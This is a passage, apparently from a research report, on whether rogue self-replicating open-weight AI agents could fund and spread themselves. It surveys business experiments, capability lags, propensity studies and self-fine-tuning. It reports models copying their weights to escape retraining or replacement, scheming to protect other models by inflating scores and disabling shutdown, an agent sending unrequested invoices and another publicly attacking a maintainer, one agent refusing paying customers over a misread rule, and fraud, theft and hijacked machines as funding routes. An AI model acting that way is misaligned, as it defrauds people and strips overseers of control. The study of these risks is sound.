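The most direct evidence comes from giving agents money and telling them to make more. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven models each had $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. After 72 hours, their only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself.

The agents spent about $360 of their money and used about $2,800 worth of inference, or roughly $5.60 of inference per agent per hour of the test. That average includes long idle periods, since almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for over 40 hours in a row. The seven businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total.

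One of the seven was Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026) lists Qwen 3.8 versions among the leading open-weight models, so this was probably a test of an open model. Qwen built a working service that checked the quality of public software projects and persuaded one user to recommend it online in exchange for a free report, but nobody bought anything.

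Two other open models did no better with more time and human help. *AI Startup Race Week 2 Results*, a post on Indie Hackers, a forum for people who run small online businesses, describes seven coding agents with budgets of $100 each. A person handled distribution but wrote no code. After two weeks, all seven had launched products, but none had a customer. The open models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro held the top two places, partly because Kimi had received feedback from real users. The closed models had not sold anything either, so the open models' main problem was evidently not that they were behind the best closed ones.

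Starting with an existing business didn't help much. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a closed model took over an iPhone app with 61 users. A day later, the app had 66 users, but the business had no new revenue and $99.50 less cash.

Andon Labs' test in December produced the first steady sales. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three closed models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, and each product had to be something a customer couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot. The last column of the table shows the average loss divided by 77 hours.

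| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Loss per hour, before computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $1.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $2.64 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $3.32 |

The growth condition's r was negative for all three models, so none of them could have paid any rent. Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little. It turned away paying customers because it applied the rule on delivery times too strictly.

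Fable's result is more informative because it found things people would pay for, such as energy reports for builders and same-day printed funeral programmes. But the advertising cost too much. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that the funeral business made two sales and still lost $503. All the sales came through Google Ads, and only 1.7% of people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

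If Fable had matched that 4%, its revenue would have risen to about $1,640 at the same prices and number of clicks. Its five businesses spent about $1,700, so they would have come close to breaking even before counting the cost of computing. Andon Labs likewise concludes that leading models are close to running a profitable business. Three days is also a short time to judge a new company, since advertisements usually need adjusting and customers may come back.

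AI agents have done better with vending machines, at least where people provide the premises. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese news account, reports that the AI running Andon Labs' first machine, in Anthropic's office, gave stock away and turned down good deals. By the end of 2025, the best models could run such machines at a profit. A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, which agents have run since April 2026, were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and wages.

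Simulations allow a rough comparison with what open models can earn. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, or $1.77 an hour. The open model GLM-5.2 came sixth, behind a model that finished with $9,047, so it made no more than about a dollar an hour. A good human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

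A dollar an hour is far less than it costs to rent the eight-GPU server that a model like GLM-5.2 needs. The agent could instead pay a hosting company for the model's output only when it had a decision to make. It might then make a profit, but it would depend on a company that could cut it off.

### Freelance work

Freelancing avoids the cost of advertising a new business, and agents are improving at it quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects from the freelance market, such as animations, floor plans and web apps. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects are worth more than $140,000 in total and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. That averages about $580 and 25 hours per project.

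According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges considered Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of the projects. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. When the index came out less than a year earlier, the best agent scored 2.5%. The published comparison includes only closed models.

At these scores, if clients paid only for acceptable work and the completed projects were of average value, Fable 5 would earn about $92 per attempt and Opus 4.8 about $49. The researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project on inference and Opus 4.8 up to $50. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so both models may have been close to breaking even on computing costs.

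An agent looking for real commissions would do worse than this calculation suggests. Clients would have to choose it over people with years of good reviews, and it would disappoint most of the clients who chose it. It could not easily hold back its bad work, because models are poor judges of these projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that people accepted. But an agent could specialise in the kinds of project it does well, which the index doesn't allow.

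Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, which is about 10 cents a post or $1.19 an hour. They also report that the open model MiniMax M2.5 can cost as little as about $1 an hour to run. At those rates, an agent would save about $32 a week and need more than seven months to save $1,000. This example is hypothetical and assumes that the agent has no other expenses and that the platform keeps paying for its posts.

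### Holding money without a bank

In the business tests, people gave the agents bank accounts and payment services. A rogue agent would have to get these itself, and they usually require a legal identity. In Andon Labs' test, even giving a date of birth on a sign-up form caused trouble. Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity".

A program can hold cryptocurrency without giving anyone a name, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it. Qu and colleagues list services that accept cryptocurrency for access to language models, and say that some cloud companies are starting to accept it for servers. They also describe several ways for copies of a model to share money. If each copy has its own wallet, nobody can stop them all by emptying one, but a copy may lose its savings when it loses its machine. A shared wallet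 avoids that loss, but it gives anyone who obtains the key control over the whole group's funds.

A wallet makes it easier for a model to pay for computing, but not to find customers. A builder who needs an energy report will expect to pay by card and to get a refund if the report is wrong. Qu and colleagues themselves find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long periods.

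### Competition from everyone with the same model

Agents will probably get better at selling, but other people can rent the same models. If an agent can earn $3 an hour from work that costs $1.50 in computing, thousands of people will set up agents to do that work, and customers will choose the cheapest, which pushes the price towards the cost of computing. If the price falls to $1.60 an hour, the replicator in the earlier example takes 14 months to double instead of 28 days.

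The replicator's own growth would also push prices down. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 copies, and to keep earning $3 an hour each, they would need a total of about $27 million a year from customers.

Even a few sellers have difficulty agreeing to keep prices up. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which two closed models and the open model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

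A rogue agent running a large model only for itself would also have higher costs than competitors who buy access from a company that serves many customers with one copy. Legitimate sellers can also sign contracts, build a reputation and recover money through the courts.

A rogue agent could charge slightly more than the cost of computing and still undercut human sellers, who want to be paid for their time, but only while the business needs human attention. Once agents can run such a business alone, a human owner spends no time on it and can start a hundred more, so the rogue agent's advantage shrinks as agents become more capable. It could still make money for a while by finding a need that nobody else had noticed, but it would have to keep finding new ones as others copied it. Competition therefore makes steady growth through honest work unlikely, though a few copies could still earn just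 enough to pay for their computing.

### Fraud and free machines

Fraud is less exposed to price competition because victims don't compare prices. The risk of prison also deters many people from crime, which leaves more money for those who commit it, and an AI agent has no reason to be deterred by prison.

But fraud isn't automatically profitable. When email companies blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices through Stripe, for a total of $12,350. Nobody had ordered the work, although the model described this as "a legitimate sales action" in its reasoning. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run after recipients complained, and cancelled the invoices. Two payments at the average of $247 would have covered what a typical agent in the test spent on inference, but nobody had paid. The run ended too early to show how many people eventually would have. The complaints do show that crude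 fraud quickly attracts attention, and card companies can reverse payments.

A theft could matter more than a steady income. If an agent stole $100,000 in cryptocurrency, it could rent an A100 for more than seven years, or spend $1,000 to start each of 50 copies and pay their rent for about 28 days. One success would cover the cost of many failures, so average hourly income is a poor guide to what such an agent could afford. METR's doubts about whether agents can withstand fraud-prevention teams and police apply most strongly to theft.

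Hijacked machines change the calculation most because the agent pays nothing for computing. Competition might push the price of work down to $1.50 an hour, the cost of renting an A100, leaving sellers who rent with no profit. An agent on a stolen A100 would keep the whole $1.50. If a new copy still cost $1,000 to set up, the number of copies could double every 28 days. If the agent could also take over new machines without spending money, it would not need an income to grow, and its growth would depend on how quickly owners removed it.

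## Are open models capable enough, compared with closed ones?

Open models are probably good enough to keep copies running on poorly defended machines, but not to defeat organisations that protect themselves with the best closed models. The best open models are three to four months behind the best publicly available closed models on broad measures of ability. Recent estimates put them four to seven months behind at hacking.

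How much the lag between open and closed models matters depends on what a replicator has to do. It needs a roughly fixed level of skill to survive unnoticed on neglected machines. Open models reach any fixed level some months after closed ones, so a longer lag only delays the danger. To prevail against a bank or a government, a replicator has to outperform whatever AI its target uses. That AI keeps improving too, so open models could keep getting better and never catch up.

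### How researchers measure the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score and counted the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

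According to Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open models, the index uses item response theory. This statistical method from exam design estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests.

The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by 29 days since then because no better open model has been released. The lag on any given day therefore depends partly on who released a model last.

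*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) makes a similar comparison for hacking. It uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The top-scoring open model, GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Epoch AI's figure is longer than Raschka's mainly because it measures a different skill. On the general version of the index, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October comparison was also published before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, though that model may not have narrowed the gap in hacking, because Moonshot says it removed cyberattack material from the training data. Epoch AI also measured reasoning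 about photographs of half-built furniture, where it put the lag at about seven months.

Different tests can give different lags for the same model. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and puts the model level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 (a lag of about six months), and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 (about four months).

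CAISI therefore found open models closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, the reverse of Epoch AI's result. The British evidence falls in between. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Relying on open models to be especially bad at hacking would be unwise.

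The lag also seems longer on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the difference suggests that this raises open models' scores more than closed models' scores. The private tests are more like what a replicator would face on an unfamiliar machine.

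Researchers also disagree about the trend. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it peaked at 9.8 months just before that, with DeepSeek V3, and shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. All of these estimates exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind the strongest existing models may be longer than these figures suggest.

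### The largest models and the ones that move easily

The best open models are usually hard for a replicator to move between machines. Kimi K3's files would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, compared with seven minutes for Qwen3.6-27B, and few of the receiving machines could run Kimi K3.

Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a gaming card are 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier. If that is still true, they are roughly two to nine months behind the largest open models. The difference is clearest in tasks with many steps. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.2 completed the full sequence of replication steps, but small models made mistakes over the sequence.

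This trade-off may be getting weaker. Artificial Analysis gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest intelligence scores among open models, and the name "Flash" suggests that the DeepSeek model is a smaller, faster version of a larger one. A network could also run a strong model on a few large machines to plan for many weak models, as the worm in FakeCorp did, but it would depend on those few machines.

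### Long tasks and recovering from mistakes

The best evidence on long tasks comes from METR's time horizons. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The longest tasks that closed models can handle double in length about every 5.5 months, so at any moment a closed model can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long:

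2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The same lag would mean a much bigger difference if progress sped up. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every two months, a model 4.4 months behind could complete tasks only about a fifth as long.

Mozilla, a long-standing supporter of open software, puts the doubling time for open models at 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is weak because the measurements are becoming unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

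A time horizon is also a poor guide to survival, because it is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, but an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 30 minutes.

Small risks add up quickly over a long job. Suppose an agent completes half of the jobs that take an expert 12 hours, and its risk of a fatal mistake is the same for every hour's worth of work. It would complete a job that takes an expert 168 hours about once in 16,000 attempts (0.5 to the power of 14). Yet the worm in FakeCorp kept going for a week, because nobody was watching and its many failures barely set it back.

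Against real defenders, some mistakes would end a replication attempt, and current agents handle that badly. METR's study of agents inside AI companies found that the agents were much weaker when they couldn't improve by trial and error. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives an example. A METR researcher collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. Agents also made obvious mistakes that drew attention to what they were doing.

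Having many copies partly makes up for this weakness. When a mistake ends one copy, the others can learn from it if that copy's notes reach them, so the population can learn by trial and error even when each copy gets only one try. But defenders learn from the same failures, and the population learns faster than they do only if most of the people whose machines it uses never tell each other what they have seen.

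### METR's judgement on GPT-5

In August 2025, METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR thought small improvements on the model would not create that risk either. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose in the evaluation.

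METR renewed this judgement in November, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and made a forecast for the next six months. It expected new models to fail more than half the time on tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One of its examples was setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails, and an AI replicating itself on unreliable machines would have to do much the same.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from September, months after the period that forecast covered, so open models have now passed the capability level it covered. The forecast may still hold for them, but it is no longer a reason for confidence.

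METR has not clearly replaced it. Its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains no separate verdict on rogue replication, though METR still considered limited capability more important than alignment in holding down the risk of catastrophic loss of control. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, again mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal report.

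If limited ability is the main protection against autonomous replication by the best closed models, it should also protect against replication by weaker open models. But this protection is temporary, and it is the only one when an open model runs outside any company.

### Starting inside a company or outside

The most influential stories of AI takeover begin with a closed model. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its own models to speed up its research. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of its model Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's goals differ from the company's, and in one of the scenario's two endings it designs a successor loyal to itself. People give that successor more and more power until it no longer needs them and kills them.

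In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does not have to escape or find its own computers, because its developer supplies everything it needs. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant by another writer, departs from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when AI agents begin replicating outside anyone's control. This is closer to the open-weight case, since rogue systems spread in the outside world while companies keep building stronger models.

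METR's study of agents inside AI companies is the closest evidence on whether a model could replicate from inside the company that developed it. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic working out what a hostile Claude could do there. According to 80,000 Hours, a model with an employee's permissions could have obtained enough unmonitored computing to run about one copy of a frontier model. Rein expected Anthropic to catch the model within days, or at most weeks, if it took enough actions to achieve anything. Anthropic and OpenAI also required two people to approve access to the weights.

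The table compares this route with two that begin outside a company.

| | Closed model inside its company | Closed model that has escaped with its weights | Open model outside any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Employees' permissions and the company's chips | Only machines it can buy or seize | Only machines it can buy or seize |
| Ability | The best in existence, including unreleased models | The best at the time of the escape | Months behind, but better with each new release |
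| Secrecy | Its actions blend in with permitted work, but one company holds all the records | Its developer may notice the theft and warn others | Nobody knows to look for it, but its many copies leave traces in many places |
| Speed | Potentially very fast, with huge numbers of chips in one place | Slow at first, because each copy needs several servers | Under an hour per copy for a small model in prepared tests, and slower against real defences |
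| Plausible harm | Sabotaged safety research or a corrupted successor, and at worst a takeover | Serious cyberattacks, and at worst a takeover | Fraud, spam, break-ins and stolen computing |

The most dangerous route is from inside an AI company, because a system that influences how the company trains its next model can gain ability as well as computing power. An open model running outside the company cannot influence that training, and it lacks access to the thousands of chips that would let it do a year's worth of thinking in a week.

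But a company has a good chance of stopping AI copies early if they run on machines it owns, because it controls those machines and can search all the logs. No single organisation can do this for copies spread across many owners' machines, and nobody may know how many there are.

An escaped closed model would at first be stronger than open ones. If it could not train itself further, open models would catch up within months, assuming the lag between open and closed models stayed about the same. The head start would matter most if the escaped model could use those months to do something a weaker model could not.

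### A nuisance, or a base for stronger models

A population of rogue open models that appeared tomorrow would probably be a nuisance, wasting computing power, cheating people and breaking into badly maintained machines, as criminals with ordinary malware already do. Banks, cloud companies and governments could use closed models that are months ahead to find its copies and repair the flaws it exploits. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The population would also spend much of its effort replacing lost copies, leaving less for anything more ambitious.

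Stronger AI only helps defenders who act on what it finds. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, the people who wrote the security fixes were ahead of GLM-5.3, but the browser's users weren't, because they had not yet received those fixes. Many household devices never receive fixes, and their owners don't use AI to defend them. Open models therefore need only a fixed level of capability to break into those devices, and they have probably reached it or will soon.

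The more worrying argument is that a population of agents could become more capable over time. Its hijacked machines, stolen accounts, money and notes about what has worked would all remain useful with a different model. When a developer published a better open model, the agents could download it and become more capable within a day. If Mozilla's trend continued, a population that lasted a year and upgraded regularly would be able to handle tasks about eight times as long as at the start. Such a network could also run closed weights that someone leaked or stole, or a closed model that escaped and would otherwise have to find machines by itself.

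Hardware limits this. A closed model with five trillion parameters would take up 2.5 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, and running one copy would take about five servers with eight H100s each. A botnet of TV boxes couldn't run it, however many boxes it had. A network would have to keep control of large, expensive machines, which owners watch most closely. Its agents would also have to be willing to hand over to a successor whose goals might differ from their own.

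Defenders would also get stronger models, at the same time or earlier. Replacing the weights would therefore make a population better at surviving, but would not necessarily bring it closer to overpowering anyone. That could change if its members gained an advantage that does not depend on their model, such as control of many good GPUs, or if closed weights leaked and briefly removed the gap.

The longer a replicating population lasts, the more likely it is to switch to a better model than the one it started with. If owners clear it off their machines within weeks, a better model will rarely come out in time. If it survives for a year on machines that nobody checks, its original model will be a poor guide to what it can do.

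## Who or what would set an open model replicating?

The most likely cause is a person who either releases a replicator on purpose or launches an independent agent and loses control of it. In some tests, models have copied themselves or moved another model's weights without being told to, but those tests gave them a reason and an easy way to do it.

### Three ways it could begin

Someone could tell an agent to copy itself and leave it running. Researchers have done this in closed networks and on rented machines. Air and colleagues expect criminals and government-linked groups to want a worm that works this way, for example to evade sanctions or to keep access to a network while its defenders try to remove them. Open weights help these people a great deal, because there is no company to stop them.

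Most of them would want to keep control, though. An author who loses control of a worm can no longer profit from it, but it still attracts the police. So a deliberate release would probably turn into rogue replication through a mistake, or because the author gives up or goes to prison while the copies keep running. Somebody might also release an uncontrolled replicator out of curiosity or conviction, and with an open model it takes only one person to do so.

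A person could also give an agent a broad goal, such as making money, and stop paying attention. The agent might then copy itself because more copies could earn more, even though its owner never thought of that. If it runs on its own copy of an open model, no AI company can cut off its access.

Finally, a model could start copying itself unprompted, in the middle of some unrelated task. The developer of a closed model can monitor the servers it runs on, but an open model runs on many machines where nobody is looking for such behaviour. Tests could easily miss a rare tendency. Suppose a model tried to copy itself in one task out of 100,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss this 99% of the time, but if users gave the model a million tasks each day, they would set off about ten attempts. Most of those attempts would probably fail, since agents often fail even when researchers tell them to replicate.

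### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. Staying on helps an agent with almost any task that takes time, even if it doesn't fear death, because the task may never get done if someone switches it off. Air and colleagues apply the argument to models trained on long tasks, because such a model does better the longer it survives and the more resources it controls.

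Making a copy is one way for an agent to survive. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 100-day task and a 1% chance of being shut down each day has about a 37% chance of finishing. If it starts a copy on another machine with an equal but independent risk of shutdown, the chance that at least one of them finishes is about 60%. An exact copy has the same weights and instructions, so it will presumably pursue the same goal.

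Omohundro's argument applies to some agents more than others. An agent whose task takes ten minutes gains almost nothing from a copy, and an agent that counts obeying its operator as part of its goal has no reason to resist when the operator tells it to stop. Copying can also backfire if it makes the operator suspicious. Good training and clear instructions can therefore counteract the pressure Omohundro describes, at least in principle.

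People often object that present models have no lasting goals. A model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, and Air and colleagues accept that current systems may not have persistent motivations to replicate. A harness can supply a lasting goal by storing it in a file and showing it to the model each time the model starts work. But somebody has to write at least the first version of that file, so an agent's lasting goal usually comes from a person.

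### Agents that people launched to live for themselves

Some researchers have written such files on purpose. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that the team launched on the open internet with no task except to keep themselves going. Five used closed models, and one used Gemma 4 26B, an open model running locally. Members of the team had earlier worked on an Ethereum program meant to acquire resources and replicate.

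The team built the agents on OpenClaw, whose standard instructions included a rule against pursuing self-preservation, replication or power. After about a month, the researchers deleted that rule and told the agents they were artificial life. The agents then started many more activities on their own initiative. The researchers made other changes during the same period, so they don't know how much of the increase came from the new wording.

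Each agent began with $600, and running out of money counted as death. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. After about 12 weeks, the agents' only earned income was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of one agent's essays. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to survive. The result supports the objection about lasting goals, because the agents did badly even with a written instruction to persist.

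The agents did take one step towards replication when they together designed an "Escape Pod" procedure, under which an encrypted copy of an agent may move to another machine once the rest of the group agrees that its host machine has failed. This would restore a lost agent rather than increase the number of agents. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or get around their controls, though they were watching closely and could stop any agent.

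An agent with an ordinary job may also take hostile steps that few owners would want when someone gets in its way. Anthropic (2026) recalls the case of MJ Rathbun, an autonomous OpenClaw agent that offered code to matplotlib, a software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind, though it didn't copy itself.

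### What tests of propensity have found

The best-known results on self-exfiltration date from December 2024 and concern models that are now long out of date. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus, a closed model, on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. This gave the model a strong motive to exfiltrate its weights, and according to Air and colleagues it did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition, which lacked that motive. Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Those models also had a motive, and Air and colleagues give no control rate for that experiment.

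Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents would replicate without being told to. They put 21 agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops copies of a program as demand changes. The 21 include three models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every agent ran ten times in each of two situations.

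In one situation, the agent's own service was receiving too many requests and the agent had to bring it back to a healthy state. In the other, an automatic process was removing copies of the service and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions never mentioned copying, but they left the agent few other options. A human engineer would add copies to handle an overload, and the researchers counted the overload task as complete only if the agent reached at least three copies. The agents also already had permission to use the cluster.

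The more informative measure is how often agents made more copies than they needed. Under heavy load, 14 of the 21 did so at least once, and 11 did so when their service was shrinking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models made too many copies.

| Model | Weights | Heavy load | Shrinking service |
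|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | Open | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 40% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 10% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0% | 90% |

The same model could show restraint in one situation and make too many copies in the other, so these figures don't measure a fixed trait. The excess was also small in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 6.6 copies per run under heavy load, which looks more like careless engineering than an escape.

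In a follow-up, the researchers told agents not to use any cluster resources, which left no obvious way to do the task. The closed model o4-mini had replicated in nine of ten runs and now did so in two. When the researchers also told it that failure would lead to its shutdown, it replicated in three. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a threat to survival can override a rule, but the difference is a single run. The open model Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, broke the rule in nine of ten runs with or without the threat.

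*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a newer experiment with seven models, including the open models GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each had a routine job, such as grading another model or managing the server that held that model's weights, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven protected the other model at significant rates, using methods that included inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, moved the weights in up to 97% of trials.

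The researchers had not told the models to protect anything, and had not stressed the importance of their task. But they had written files describing each model's relationship with the other, and built a scenario in which a rescue was easy. Dawn Song, who led the work, doesn't know why the models acted as they did. Possible reasons include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm picked up in safety training.

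Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research that found earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed achieving the goal. Without that wording, the risk of scheming fell to almost nothing.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *SchemeArena*, which measured how often models secretly pursued aims their users had not chosen. The open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B did so in 81% and 79% of scenarios when the prompt gave them a long-term goal. With no such goal and no pressure, the models tested did so in 22–32% of scenarios. Both sets of rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved. Many of the long-term goals were also goals like self-preservation, so the models were partly doing what the prompt said.

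Elstner summarises a study without that selection, which found rates near zero except for Gemini 3 Pro, at 3% in one setting. Prompts written to encourage independence could produce high rates, but wording from real products rarely did. This result is consistent with the AI Security Institute's report of no spontaneous replication attempts.

Højmark and Newman's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) reports that the open model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might influence its later training. This happened in ordinary tests at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, that didn't mention training or future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted. The finding weakens the claim that present models never think beyond the current task, but it doesn't concern replication, and a model can think about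 its future without trying to copy itself.

### Why refusals protect less in an open model

Developers train models to refuse requests that the models often already have the skills to carry out. Someone who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it on examples of compliance, which can weaken its refusals while leaving most of its skills intact. Closed models also learn to refuse through training, but their developers can add filters and monitoring that don't come with a downloaded model.

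Hintze gives a harmless example. He asked 34 models to write a small program that trains a tiny language model to reproduce itself. The only refusal came from a closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, where the provider's content filter blocked the request. Two of the open models wrote programs that worked.

People can get past some open models' safeguards without fine-tuning. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer.

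Refusal rates are therefore of little use in judging the risk of a deliberate release, because the person would choose a model that seldom refuses, or train the refusals away, and would need to succeed only once. They are also of little use for a model that starts replicating unprompted, because it has no request to refuse. They matter most for an agent with a broad goal whose owner never intended it to replicate. That owner has probably left the safeguards in place, and the model may refuse when its plan requires breaking into someone's server.

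### The likeliest start, and whether it matters later

A deliberate release is by far the most likely origin of a replicator that breaks into machines. Every working chain of copies so far started with an instruction to spread, and the most successful worm also needed an elaborate harness that people had built for it. An agent that began replicating without being told to would have to rely on the software it already had. Neglect is a more plausible origin for agents that are mostly text files and move to rented servers, because their owners already give them accounts, money and little supervision.

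The owner of an infected machine has to remove the copies of a replicator however they originated, but their origin affects how dangerous they are. An author who stays involved can repair a failing worm and give it a better model, but the police can arrest that author, who may know how to stop it. In Air and colleagues' longest chain, each copy passed on the original instruction, so the last had the same aim as the first. A replicator first told to steal would keep stealing, while the descendants of a neglected sales agent might only send a lot of spam. These differences in behaviour may shrink if copies can edit their own files and those with edits that help them spread become the most common.

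An outbreak would be hardest to fix if the model began replicating without being told to. Removing the copies would end an outbreak that a person caused, at least until someone tried again. But if the tendency to replicate came from the published weights, every downloaded copy of the model would have it too, and any machine running one could start another outbreak.

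## What happens if an agent fine-tunes its own weights?

An agent that fine-tuned its own weights could probably get better at a narrow skill, but it would risk changing its goals. Nobody has yet shown a deployed replicating system doing this. In the replication experiments so far, some agents changed their notes or code, but their models' weights stayed the same. The evidence on self-training comes from laboratory studies of models that train themselves or other models, and from Hintze's tiny replicators.

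### The self-training loop

Someone who uses a closed model can change an agent's prompt, harness and notes. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, but the developer can see the training data and keeps the new weights. An agent with its own copy of an open model could choose the training data, run the training and test the result itself, then replace its old weights with the new ones if the test went well. The data might be records of its own successful attempts, public examples, or answers from a stronger model.

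Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the training much cheaper. A neural network stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new W = W + B × A

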